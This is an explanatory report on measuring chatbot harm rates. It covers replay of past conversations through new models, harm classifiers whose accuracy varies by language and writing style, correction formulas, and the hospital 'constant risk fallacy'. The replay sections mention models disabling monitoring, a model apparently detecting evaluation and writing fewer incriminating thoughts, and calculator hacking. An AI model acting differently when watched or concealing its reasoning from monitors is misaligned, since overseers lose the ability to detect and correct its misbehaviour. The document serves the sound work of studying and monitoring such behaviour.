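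### Rates that move while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues also compared how much weekly rates varied within the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments with how much rates changed from one model to the next. For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between successive models, but the reverse was true for the categories with the largest variation.

This is the most direct evidence so far that harm rates can change a lot without a new model, but it doesn't prove that shifts in the case mix caused the changes. The team warns that OpenAI updated the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and made other adjustments during the same periods. Chance may also have contributed. The study's GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a category with a rate of 10 per 100,000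 would appear only once or twice a week.

The team drew its stored conversations from the whole of each earlier deployment, hoping to even out seasonal changes. It now thinks the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

### Forecasts revised after release

The team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then made the replay environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so it could not have adjusted the new forecasts to fit them.

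After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes that had favoured replay. A programming error had weakened the forecasts based on challenging prompts. Someone had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The table shows the number of categories in which replay scored better at each stage and the p-value for its average advantage.

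| Stage | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either rival. The final result against challenging prompts has a p-value just below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published every stage, including the corrections that weakened their case.

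OpenAI has not checked its forecasts for every release. It later wrote that it could not fairly validate the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 system card because the replay pipeline had since changed too much. An operator that wants to check its forecasts should keep a working copy of the pipeline that produced them.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people who contributed them got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the rates in 19 categories with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

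About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the main study, which covered three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. Replay on WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking at about its real rate in this replay, although the models in the original conversations did not have that flaw.

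Six of the categories are most relevant to agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme errors probably account for much of that figure, because the reported average error factor for the misalignment categories, most of which are agentic, is only 3.6. Even so, old chats are a poor substitute for agent traffic, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

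Public conversations also provide a common reference mix for comparing different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and asked GPT-5.4 whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

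That agreement is surprising, since Petri tests for serious misconduct and WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely measure general quality, such as knowing when to refuse. If newer models do better on both tests, that alone would produce much of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was another OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

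### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are much harder to replay than chats because their tools act on the outside world. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files will have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the operator is trying to predict.

OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools. In a test on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees, a judge compared each replayed run with the original and tried to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the replay for the real run only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5% after the team gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This is close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.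 But the team had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, and later replays of newer models did less well.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two newer models. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems. The difference is too large to be chance, but it has two possible explanations besides better behaviour by Astra.

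Astra may have detected that it was being tested. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags after OpenAI removed the tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, but this can't rule out awareness that doesn't appear in the reasoning. The judge classified Astra's replays as real runs 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this better evidence on this point because the original runs came from several models.

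Flags may also have fallen partly because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. The monitor relies on the model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts.

In ordinary chat, replay has a clearer advantage over invented tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It classified about 99% or more of conventional evaluations as tests.

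### What replay cannot predict

Replay holds the case mix fixed, so it ignores one of the two things that determine the crude harm rate. Before the hypothetical chatbot's riskier month, a replay of baseline requests would have forecast 3.35 harm events per 100,000. That forecast would have been correct for the model on baseline requests, but the actual rate was 7.65 because three times as many attacks arrived. A new model can also change what people ask for, especially if it can do something the previous model couldn't. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that replay would remain accurate after a major change in a model's abilities.

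Replay also stops after one answer, so the count leaves out how the new model responds when a user gets a partial answer to a dangerous question and presses for more. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the team gives no figures. The result might also differ for attacks that build up slowly.

Measuring rare harms requires large samples. OpenAI writes that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is even harder. In its audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the team assumed it would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times. A kind is nearly certain to occur ten times only if its expected count is about 20 or more, so the audit could rule out only kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000.

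For the hypothetical chatbot, replaying 200,000 baseline requests would produce about 7 harm events with the old model and 13 with a model twice as dangerous, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million requests, the counts would be about 34 and 67, and the difference would be clear. Oversampling risky requests or using tail-risk estimation would reduce the number of requests needed.

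### Replay alongside a live chart

A live risk-adjusted chart covers much of what replay leaves out, including new requests as they arrive and the later turns of real conversations, and it keeps accumulating evidence after release. But it can detect harm only after the harm has reached users, and it depends on a risk model that may be wrong. Replay can test an AI model before release and also check the risk model.

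For that check, the operator replays requests in the opposite direction, sending the current month's requests to the old model. This measures their expected harms directly instead of predicting them from each request's characteristics. The table gives the harm rates per 100,000 that an operator of the hypothetical chatbot would find with large enough samples.

| | Riskier month | Masked month |
|---|---|---|
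| Old model, baseline requests | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Current model, baseline requests | 3.35 | 6.70 |
| Old model, current requests | 7.65 | 1.80 |
| Current model, current requests | 7.65 | 3.59 |

The operator could calculate the second row before release, but the third only after the new requests arrive. Dividing the fourth row by the third gives the standardized harm ratio, which is 1.0 in the riskier month and 2.0 in the masked month.

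When the chart signals, the operator can replay recent requests through the baseline model. Suppose attackers have discovered a trick that works on both the baseline and current models. The risk model still gives adversarial requests the risk they had before the discovery, so the chart signals as if the system had got worse. The replay shows that the baseline model would have failed just as often. The operator can do this only if they have kept the baseline model running and are allowed to store the requests.

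OpenAI has published one case where replay results matched live monitoring. After replaying internal coding work, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and it saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use.

Results from tests before release and from live use can also differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers that model's August update, describes a test in which simulated users tried to draw the model into unsafe conversations about self-harm. The updated model gave safe answers 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model, yet experiments with real users showed no increase in bad answers. Both results could be right if the update made the model worse only in difficult conversations that few real users have. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate the discrepancy.

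Attacks can bias replay in either direction, because attackers refine their requests against whichever model is in service. Stored attacks worked on the old model, and a new one may resist them simply because it is different, so replaying them tends to make the new model look safer than it is. OpenAI makes a similar point about a fixed set of attacks designed to defeat its earlier models, on which it expected those models to do worse than Astra. Replaying requests collected after release tends to make the new model look worse, since attackers have adapted to it and the old model may resist their newer attacks. If both comparisons show that the new model is more dangerous, the operator can be fairly confident that this bias is not the explanation.

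## Harm classifiers that are less accurate for some languages and users

So far, the hypothetical operator has found every harm event. With 10 million responses a month, a real operator has to rely on a *harm classifier*, an automated system that labels each response harmful or not. If the classifier makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, a shift in the case mix changes the number of mistakes, so the measured harm rate changes even when the true rate does not.

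*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it correctly leaves alone. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. If r is the true harm rate, the apparent rate, which is flags divided by all responses, is

apparent rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

The apparent harm rate includes both the harms the classifier catches and the harmless responses it flags by mistake. When harm is rare, nearly all responses are harmless, so even a tiny error rate on them can produce most of the flags. Suppose the true rate is 1 per 100,000 and the classifier catches every harm, with a specificity of 99.99%. It also flags about 10 harmless responses per 100,000, so the apparent rate is about eleven times the true rate and precision is only about 9%.

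Suppose the chatbot's classifier still catches every harm, but has a specificity of 99.95% for ordinary requests in other languages and 99.99% for everything else. The table gives rates per 100,000 requests. "Expected flags" are what a risk model would predict if fitted to the same classifier's labels at baseline.

| | Baseline | Riskier month | Masked month |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harms | 3.35 | 7.65 | 3.59 |
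| False flags | 13.6 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| All flags | 16.95 | 24.45 | 15.59 |
| Expected flags | 16.95 | 24.45 | 13.80 |
| Flags divided by expected flags | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.13 |

In the riskier month, the shift between languages alone raises false flags from 13.6 to 16.8, an increase almost as large as the baseline harm rate. In the masked month, total flags fall by 8% even though the harm rate has doubled in every stratum.

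### When the errors cancel

A risk model fitted to the classifier's labels predicts the rate of flags rather than the rate of harms. For ordinary requests in other languages, it predicts 55 flags per 100,000, of which 5 are for actual harms and 50 are false. When more of these requests arrive, observed and expected flags rise together, so their ratio stays at 1.0 in the riskier month.

In the masked month, however, the ratio is 1.13 instead of 2.0, because both the observed and expected counts include the same false flags. A CUSUM built to detect a doubling drifts upwards only when the ratio exceeds 1.44, so it would probably miss the deterioration.

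The difference between the two counts is more useful than their ratio. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, gives the algebra. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in two samples, subtracting one apparent rate from the other removes the false flags:

difference in apparent rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

The masked month has 180 more flags than expected, which is the true excess of harm events. But the expected number of flags is now 1,380, and the actual number varies around it by about 37 by chance, whereas the number of harm events varied by only 13 around the expected 180. With one false alarm a year, a CUSUM rebuilt to detect a 13% rise would take about 11 days to signal, compared with about two and a half days for the original chart if there were no false flags.

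The cancellation works only while the classifier makes the same errors on each kind of request as it did at baseline, and a new version can change those errors suddenly. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose first version too readily flagged text about crime. The developers corrected one threshold and changed nothing else. On 3,000 random prompts from Polish users, the share flagged by the smaller model fell from 3.67% to 2.83%. A risk model fitted to the old version's flags would have given a ratio of 0.77, as if harm had fallen by almost a quarter.

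The false-flag rate nearly halved, from 1.20% to 0.63% of harmless prompts, but the new version's sensitivity fell from 70% to 56% on a test set that consists almost entirely of crime-related prompts. An operator can adjust for a new version by using it to relabel the stored baseline responses and then refitting the risk model. New dialects and changes in the chatbot's writing style are harder to handle because no one announces them.

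### Why test scores do not carry over to real traffic

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained another Polish classifier and compared it with existing ones on public test sets. Their ranking of the existing classifiers was very different from Wróbel and colleagues' ranking on real prompts. F1 in the table is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity.

| Classifier | Precision on real prompts | F1 on the PolyGuard-PL test set |
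|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 78% | 0.475 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 32% | 0.816 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 11% | 0.766 |

Górski and colleagues explain that both rankings can be right, because 44% of the test set is harmful but only a few per cent of the real prompts are. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful text and wrongly flags 17% of harmless text would have 81% precision on the test set and about 13% on traffic that is 2.5% harmful. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) gives a cleaner example, in which the model and the task stay the same. Llama-3-8B's precision in identifying toxic comments was 76% when half the comments were toxic and 28% when 11% were. Its sensitivity was about 98% both times.

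The Polish comparison has other weaknesses. Wróbel and colleagues judged each classifier by its own definition of harm. People checked only the prompts that at least one classifier had flagged, so the number of harmful prompts that every classifier missed is unknown. PolyGuard-PL is largely machine-translated, and its labels follow the scheme that HerBERT-PL-Guard learned in training.

Specificity also varies with the kind of harmless text. With its settings unchanged, the classifier built by Górski and colleagues wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe text in its own validation data and 10% of harmless posts in a cyberbullying test. On a Polish social media site, it flagged 86% of the posts that moderators had left up, many of them full of profanity. An operator therefore can't take specificity from a published test. If more users start asking for fiction with swearing, false flags may rise even if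 the mix of languages and attacks stays the same.

The 99.99% in the worked example is also optimistic. Bielik Guard had the lowest false-flag rate on the real Polish prompts, at 0.63%. At that rate, the hypothetical chatbot would get about 63,000 false flags a month. A count that large varies by about 250 by chance, which is more than the masked month's excess of 180. Bielik Guard's figures are for prompts, and a classifier of responses could do better or worse. Still, an operator would probably need a stricter threshold or a second check on flagged responses.

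### Languages, dialects and groups of users

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as quotations that condemn it, and hateful sentences that contain no slurs or profanity. These are some of the results for two safety classifiers:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
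|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| French | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both systems wrongly flagged fewer sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate in Hindi. A company that published only its false-flag rates would therefore seem to treat Hindi speakers best. The sentences were readable, since native speakers labelled the Arabic and Hindi ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 86% and 92%, respectively.

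Upgrading to a better classifier can also widen the accuracy gap between languages. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version reduced the share of hateful content missed in nine languages but raised it in Arabic, from 50% to 63%, and in Hindi, from 72% to 77%. After that upgrade, an operator could measure more harm among most users and less among those the classifier protects least, even if actual harm had not changed.

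The error rates on ordinary traffic would be much lower, because these sentences are deliberately difficult and the classifiers are meant mainly to screen requests to chatbots. Sabadin and colleagues have ties to a company that develops harm-detection systems, but tested none of its products.

Low sensitivity in one language can hide a serious problem there. Suppose the chatbot's classifier catches 90% of harm in English, including all attacks, but only 25% in other languages, and has no false positives. At baseline it finds 272 of the 335 harm events, and only 11 of those 272 are in other languages. If the harm rate in other languages then triples, true harms rise by 90, but the classifier finds only about 22 more. An increase of that size in a count of 272 could easily be due to chance.

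Government AI institutes have directly measured how often a model mislabels chatbot responses. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people then checked its labels. The reviewers disagreed with the label on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. These figures combine false flags with misses, and most languages had few human reviewers.

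Other work has found both under-flagging and over-flagging. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the classifier ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how classifiers can learn to score text as more likely to be unsafe just because it is in a non-Latin script.

Accuracy also varies within a language, so separating languages does not solve the problem. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 work by Sap and colleagues in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. They also cite a study in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. If a group that is wrongly flagged more often became a larger share of a chatbot's users, flags could rise within the English stratum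 without any change in harm.

### Writing style

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million English news comments already labelled by human raters. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. Individual raters flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

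This bias made toxicity appear to rise with reply depth, because replies deep in a discussion address someone more often than opening comments do. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the raters' labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Changing "you" to "they" and making similar substitutions removed two-thirds of the distortion in a 5% sample.

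Yue and Vance prove that errors which are equally common everywhere only shrink a trend like this one. Errors can create or reverse the trend only if they vary with whatever the analyst is comparing. So a chatbot's operator may be safer with a classifier that makes many errors at a steady rate than with one that makes fewer errors at a rate that changes from month to month. High overall agreement with human labels does not rule out false trends. When the researchers made seven models flag the same share of comments, the two that agreed best with the raters produced the largest false trends.

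The bias against "you" may not affect chatbots much. In a set of conversations between people and chatbots, Haiku flagged safe turns containing "you" no more often than other safe turns. Other features of a new model's style could still change the count. Vij and colleagues found that the judge's ratings differed from people's most often when a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge tended not to flag these responses, so if an update made a chatbot add warnings to more of its answers, such a judge would report less harm. Longer answers could also lower the count. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that small models missed more harmful sentences as the text grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens.

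### Checking flags and looking for missed harms

The simplest remedy is to have people check the flags. At the specificities in the worked example, the chatbot produces about 1,700 flags a month, few enough for a small team to read them all. If the reviewers are right, the confirmed count contains no false flags, so specificity no longer affects the ratio, which returns to 2.0 in the masked month. The flags in the baseline count have to be checked the same way. With 63,000 flags a month, the team could check a random sample from each stratum instead.

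Missed harms are much harder to find. If the classifier's sensitivity is 80%, about 67 harm events a month remain among 10 million unflagged responses, or one in 150,000. A random audit of any practical size will usually find none of them. Sampling high-scoring responses more heavily, as Pinterest does, helps find harms that score just below the flagging threshold, but not harms the classifier scores very low.

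The operator can also test the classifier on responses that native speakers have already judged harmful. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that when the error rate is normally around 10%, the operator needs about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 for a 5-point difference. The operator needs separate cases for each type of error.

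They also warn against simply comparing the best and worst languages. If ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and the analyst tests 100 cases in each, the gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates will average 9.2 percentage points by chance. They recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance would produce.

### Correction formulas

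If the operator knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This formula works well when harm is common. For example, an apparent rate of 10%, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, gives a true rate of 6.7%. When harm is rare, the formula subtracts one small number from another that is only slightly larger. In the chatbot's baseline month, it subtracts 13.6 false flags from 16.95 flags per 100,000, so a small error in the false-flag rate causes a large error in the result.

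Suppose an audit of 10,000 harmless responses finds that the classifier flagged one. The 95% interval for the false-flag rate then runs from about 0.3 to 56 per 100,000, and the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 17. Reading the 1,700 flagged responses would take far less work than measuring the false-flag rate precisely enough to estimate the harm rate to within 10%, which would require nearly 50 million labelled harmless responses.

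When the apparent rate is lower than the estimated false-flag rate, the formula gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to correct an AI judge's comparisons of scientific reviews, sets negative results to zero. The formula also fails when a judge misses everything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge raised no flags in one batch, so the formula had nothing to scale up. A count of zero from a judge with low sensitivity gives almost no information about how much harm occurred.

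*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the formula and shows how to divide human labelling between harmful and harmless responses to make that interval as narrow as possible. For harms as rare as the chatbot's, nearly all the labels should go to harmless responses, because uncertainty about specificity matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity.

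Correcting all traffic with one pair of error rates can make a bias worse. When Yue and Vance applied this kind of correction to Haiku's false trend, the trend grew from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level, because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (here about 0.46) and does not remove errors that vary with reply depth. An operator should therefore estimate the error rates separately for each stratum. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates for a different model assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models' answers.

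*Prediction-powered inference* avoids that assumption by using a random sample of current responses that both people and the classifier have labelled. In the version that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, the estimate is

true rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (classifier's rate in all traffic − classifier's rate in the sample)

The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The classifier has no influence when λ = 0, and the best value of λ is higher for a better classifier. Even with a poor classifier, the estimate is right on average, because the classifier's errors affect both rates in the brackets equally.

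The method still needs enough harmful examples in the human-labelled sample. Yue and Vance simulated audits with 250 human labels, in which the method's 95% intervals contained the right answer 89% of the time on average and only 55% in the worst case. Intervals from their own method, which picks the comments that most affect the result, contained it about 95% of the time. In their main dataset, 7.6% of comments were toxic, over 2,000 times the hypothetical chatbot's harm rate. Because the chatbot's harm is so rare, its operator would also have to oversample risky responses.

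### Carrying the uncertainty into the chart

An error in the assumed specificity is more dangerous on a CUSUM than in a single monthly estimate, because it pushes the score in the same direction every day. The chart built to detect a 13% rise in flags drifts upwards whenever flags exceed the expected number by more than about 6%. If specificity in English slips from 99.990% to 99.989%, false flags in English rise by a tenth. If false flags also rise by a tenth in every other stratum, total flags rise by 8%, and the chart will eventually signal even though harm has not changed.

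*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* shows how to include uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity in a single estimate. The method draws new values of both at random, within the range that the human labels allow, and repeats the correction 10,000 times. An operator could extend this to a CUSUM by drawing error rates for every stratum, recalculating the expected flags and rerunning the chart each time. If only some of the reruns signal, the alarm depends on error rates that the audits have not measured precisely enough, and the operator should label more responses before blaming the model. This extension is a proposal, and an operator would need simulations to measure how often it raises false alarms.

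A chart of confirmed flags avoids the problem with specificity but still depends on the classifier's sensitivity. If harm doubles while a new writing style halves sensitivity, the confirmed count stays the same and the chart does not signal the increase. A fixed set of labelled outputs, like the one Li proposes, would reveal the drop in sensitivity only if the operator kept adding harmful examples written in the current model's style.

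## When the same risk factor carries different risks

Mistakes in labelling responses distort the count of observed harms. The risk model assigns each request the baseline risk of the stratum the operator records it in, so mislabelled requests distort the expected harms.

Suppose stratum k has a baseline harm rate of bₖ. The adjustment assumes that requests recorded in that stratum would always have a risk of bₖ under baseline performance, whenever and wherever they arrive. Relying on this assumption when it is false is the *constant risk fallacy*, a name that comes from a 2007 paper by Nicholl. If the nₖ requests now recorded in stratum k would really have had a risk of cₖ under baseline performance, an unchanged system gets a standardized harm ratio of

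(n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + …) / (n₁b₁ + n₂b₂ + …)

instead of 1.

Leaving out a risk factor usually leaves some of the difference in case mix unadjusted. The constant risk fallacy can be worse, because it can create a difference between two providers whose crude rates were rightly equal. It may also explain why unadjusted results from non-randomised studies of treatments agreed with randomised trials better, on average, than adjusted results did. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) describes this result, which Deeks had found in earlier work.

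### Two identical hospitals

Mohammed and colleagues illustrate the fallacy with two imaginary hospitals. Both treat 1,000 patients at each of seven levels of comorbidity (illnesses besides the main one), and both have 1,500 deaths. Hospital A records every patient's level correctly, but Hospital B often records patients as healthier than they are. For example, it records half of its level 1 patients as level 0. The last row of the table follows from their figures.

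| Recorded comorbidity level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death in the model | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| Patients at hospital A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients at hospital B | 2,283 | 1,483 | 1,184 | 850 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Actual death rate at hospital B | 6.6% | 14% | 26% | 33% | 41% | 49% | 57% |

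Each hospital had 1,500 deaths, but the model predicts 1,500 at hospital A and 743 at hospital B. On the hospital scale, where 100 is average, A's ratio is therefore 100 and B's is 202. The crude comparison of deaths was correct, and the adjustment made hospital B look twice as deadly as A.

The distortion in the example comes from the difference in recording. If both hospitals under-recorded illness in the same way, their ratios would still be equal. Adjustment would then be incomplete if their patients differed, but probably still better than none.

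### Emergencies that are not emergencies

A risk factor can also mislead when every record is accurate. Patients admitted as emergencies are usually very ill, so a risk model predicts many deaths among them. But some hospitals admit people with minor problems as emergencies, while others treat them and send them home. The model predicts too many deaths at the hospitals that admit them, which lowers those hospitals' ratios of observed to expected deaths.

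English hospitals have recently had to change how they record such patients. Same-day emergency care treats and discharges people within a day. NHS England's *Impact of changes to recording of same day emergency care activity* set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for moving these cases from the inpatient data to the emergency data, and some hospitals moved early. The official mortality ratio uses only the inpatient data, so NHS England (2025) warned that the move might raise a hospital's ratio, probably because these patients rarely die but had been adding to the expected deaths. In August 2026, NHS England permanently moved the cases treated by specialty units back to the inpatient data (*Reporting same day emergency care activity*, 2026). A hospital's ratio could therefore have changed twice without any change in its care.

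Mohammed and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that covers both problems. Under their rule, a risk factor is unsafe if its recorded value would be different for the same patient at another hospital. Recorded comorbidity and emergency admission fail this test, while age, sex and the deprivation of the patient's home area pass.

A factor that passes may still be unsafe to adjust for. Wright and Shojania (2009), in *Measuring the quality of hospital care*, give the example of car ownership as a measure of wealth. Whether someone owns a car doesn't depend on which hospital they go to, but in the countryside car ownership reflects the need for transport more than income. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, imagine that diabetes is more dangerous in Glasgow than in Four Oaks, an area of the English Midlands. Adjusting for its average effect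 would then predict too few deaths among diabetics in Glasgow and too many in Four Oaks, even if both places recorded diabetes perfectly.

### The test on four English hospitals

In statistics, two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other. Mohammed and colleagues looked for interactions between hospitals and risk factors in 286,282 admissions to four hospitals in the West Midlands between April 2005 and October 2007. The hospitals' ratios ranged from 88 to 143 in the first year. They came from the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London, whose risk model had influenced similar ratios in several countries.

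The team started from the risk that the Dr Foster model predicted for each patient and added two terms:

log odds of death = log odds predicted by the model + h + g × x

Here x is the risk factor, h is the hospital's overall difference from the prediction, and g is the interaction. If g is zero, the factor has the same effect at that hospital as in the national model. A hospital that is uniformly worse than average has a g of zero, because h accounts for any difference that affects all patients equally.

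| Risk factor | Difference from the national model |
|---|---|
| Sex and deprivation | No significant interaction |
| Age | 1% higher odds of death per ten years, in one year of the data |
| Emergency admissions in the previous year | 6% to 10% higher odds for each one at three hospitals, in one year |
| Comorbidity | From 8% lower to 7% higher odds per level |
| Emergency admission | 38% to 355% higher odds |

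The comorbidity differences look small, but over the full range of levels they amount to anything from 39% lower to 50% higher odds.

Mohammed and colleagues then looked for the causes. The hospital with the lowest ratio recorded the most comorbidity, but its crude death rate and lengths of stay did not suggest that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient, the comorbidity interactions shrank and stopped being significant. This is good evidence that differences in recording caused the interactions, although the last period had about half as many admissions as the one before, which made a significant result less likely.

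Their explanation for the emergency interactions is weaker. The share of emergency patients who went home the same day varied from 10.4% to 20.4%, which they attribute to different admission policies. Across the four hospitals, 46 in 1,000 of these patients died, compared with 107 in 1,000 of the other emergency patients. At those rates, raising the same-day share from the lowest to the highest would reduce deaths among all emergency patients only from about 101 to 95 per 1,000, which is much too small a change to account for interactions of 38% or more. Differences among non-emergency patients may explain some of the rest, because the interaction compares emergency patients with non-emergency patients.

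### How large the distortion is

The Dr Foster Unit's researchers accepted that recording errors affect the ratios but disputed how much. In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) called the two-hospital example extreme and artificial. Both sides had an interest in the result. The regional health authority commissioned the critical study, and the unit gets most of its funding from the company that publishes the ratios.

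The unit later recalculated the ratios in several ways, such as without adjusting for comorbidity. Jarman, Aylin and Bottle report in *Hospital standardized mortality ratios* that the correlations between the usual ratios and the alternatives were above 0.8. But differences of up to 10 points were common, and a significant minority of hospitals could cross the limits that mark them as unusual. Leaving out emergency patients who went home alive the same day changed the ratios least, which also suggests that admission policy is a weak explanation for the large emergency interactions.

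A graph from the unit itself suggests that recording has a larger effect. According to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*, a hospital that recorded 2.5 diagnoses per patient would have a ratio about 15 to 20 points higher than one that recorded 5.5 to 6. Recording may not explain the whole gap, because the points on the graph are widely scattered and hospitals that keep poor records may also give worse care. Even if it does, 20 points is far less than the 102 in the artificial example.

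Large recording errors can be fairly harmless if they are similar everywhere. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compares hospital codes with a review of patients' medical records. For the typical risk factor, the codes captured only 53% of the patients who had it. But when the researchers identified sepsis patients from the medical records and used the codes only for risk factors, the hospitals' adjusted death rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates based entirely on medical records. When they also used the codes to identify sepsis patients, the correlation fell to 0.09. A separate chart for adversarial requests could have the same weakness, because it would include only the requests that the attack detector flags.

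### One hospital over time

An operator who compares this month with a baseline month may hope to avoid the problem, since the same company records both. Wright and Shojania argue this for hospitals. They expect the link between risk factors and death to stay fairly constant within one hospital over a few years, which would make the ratio safer for tracking one hospital over time than for ranking hospitals.

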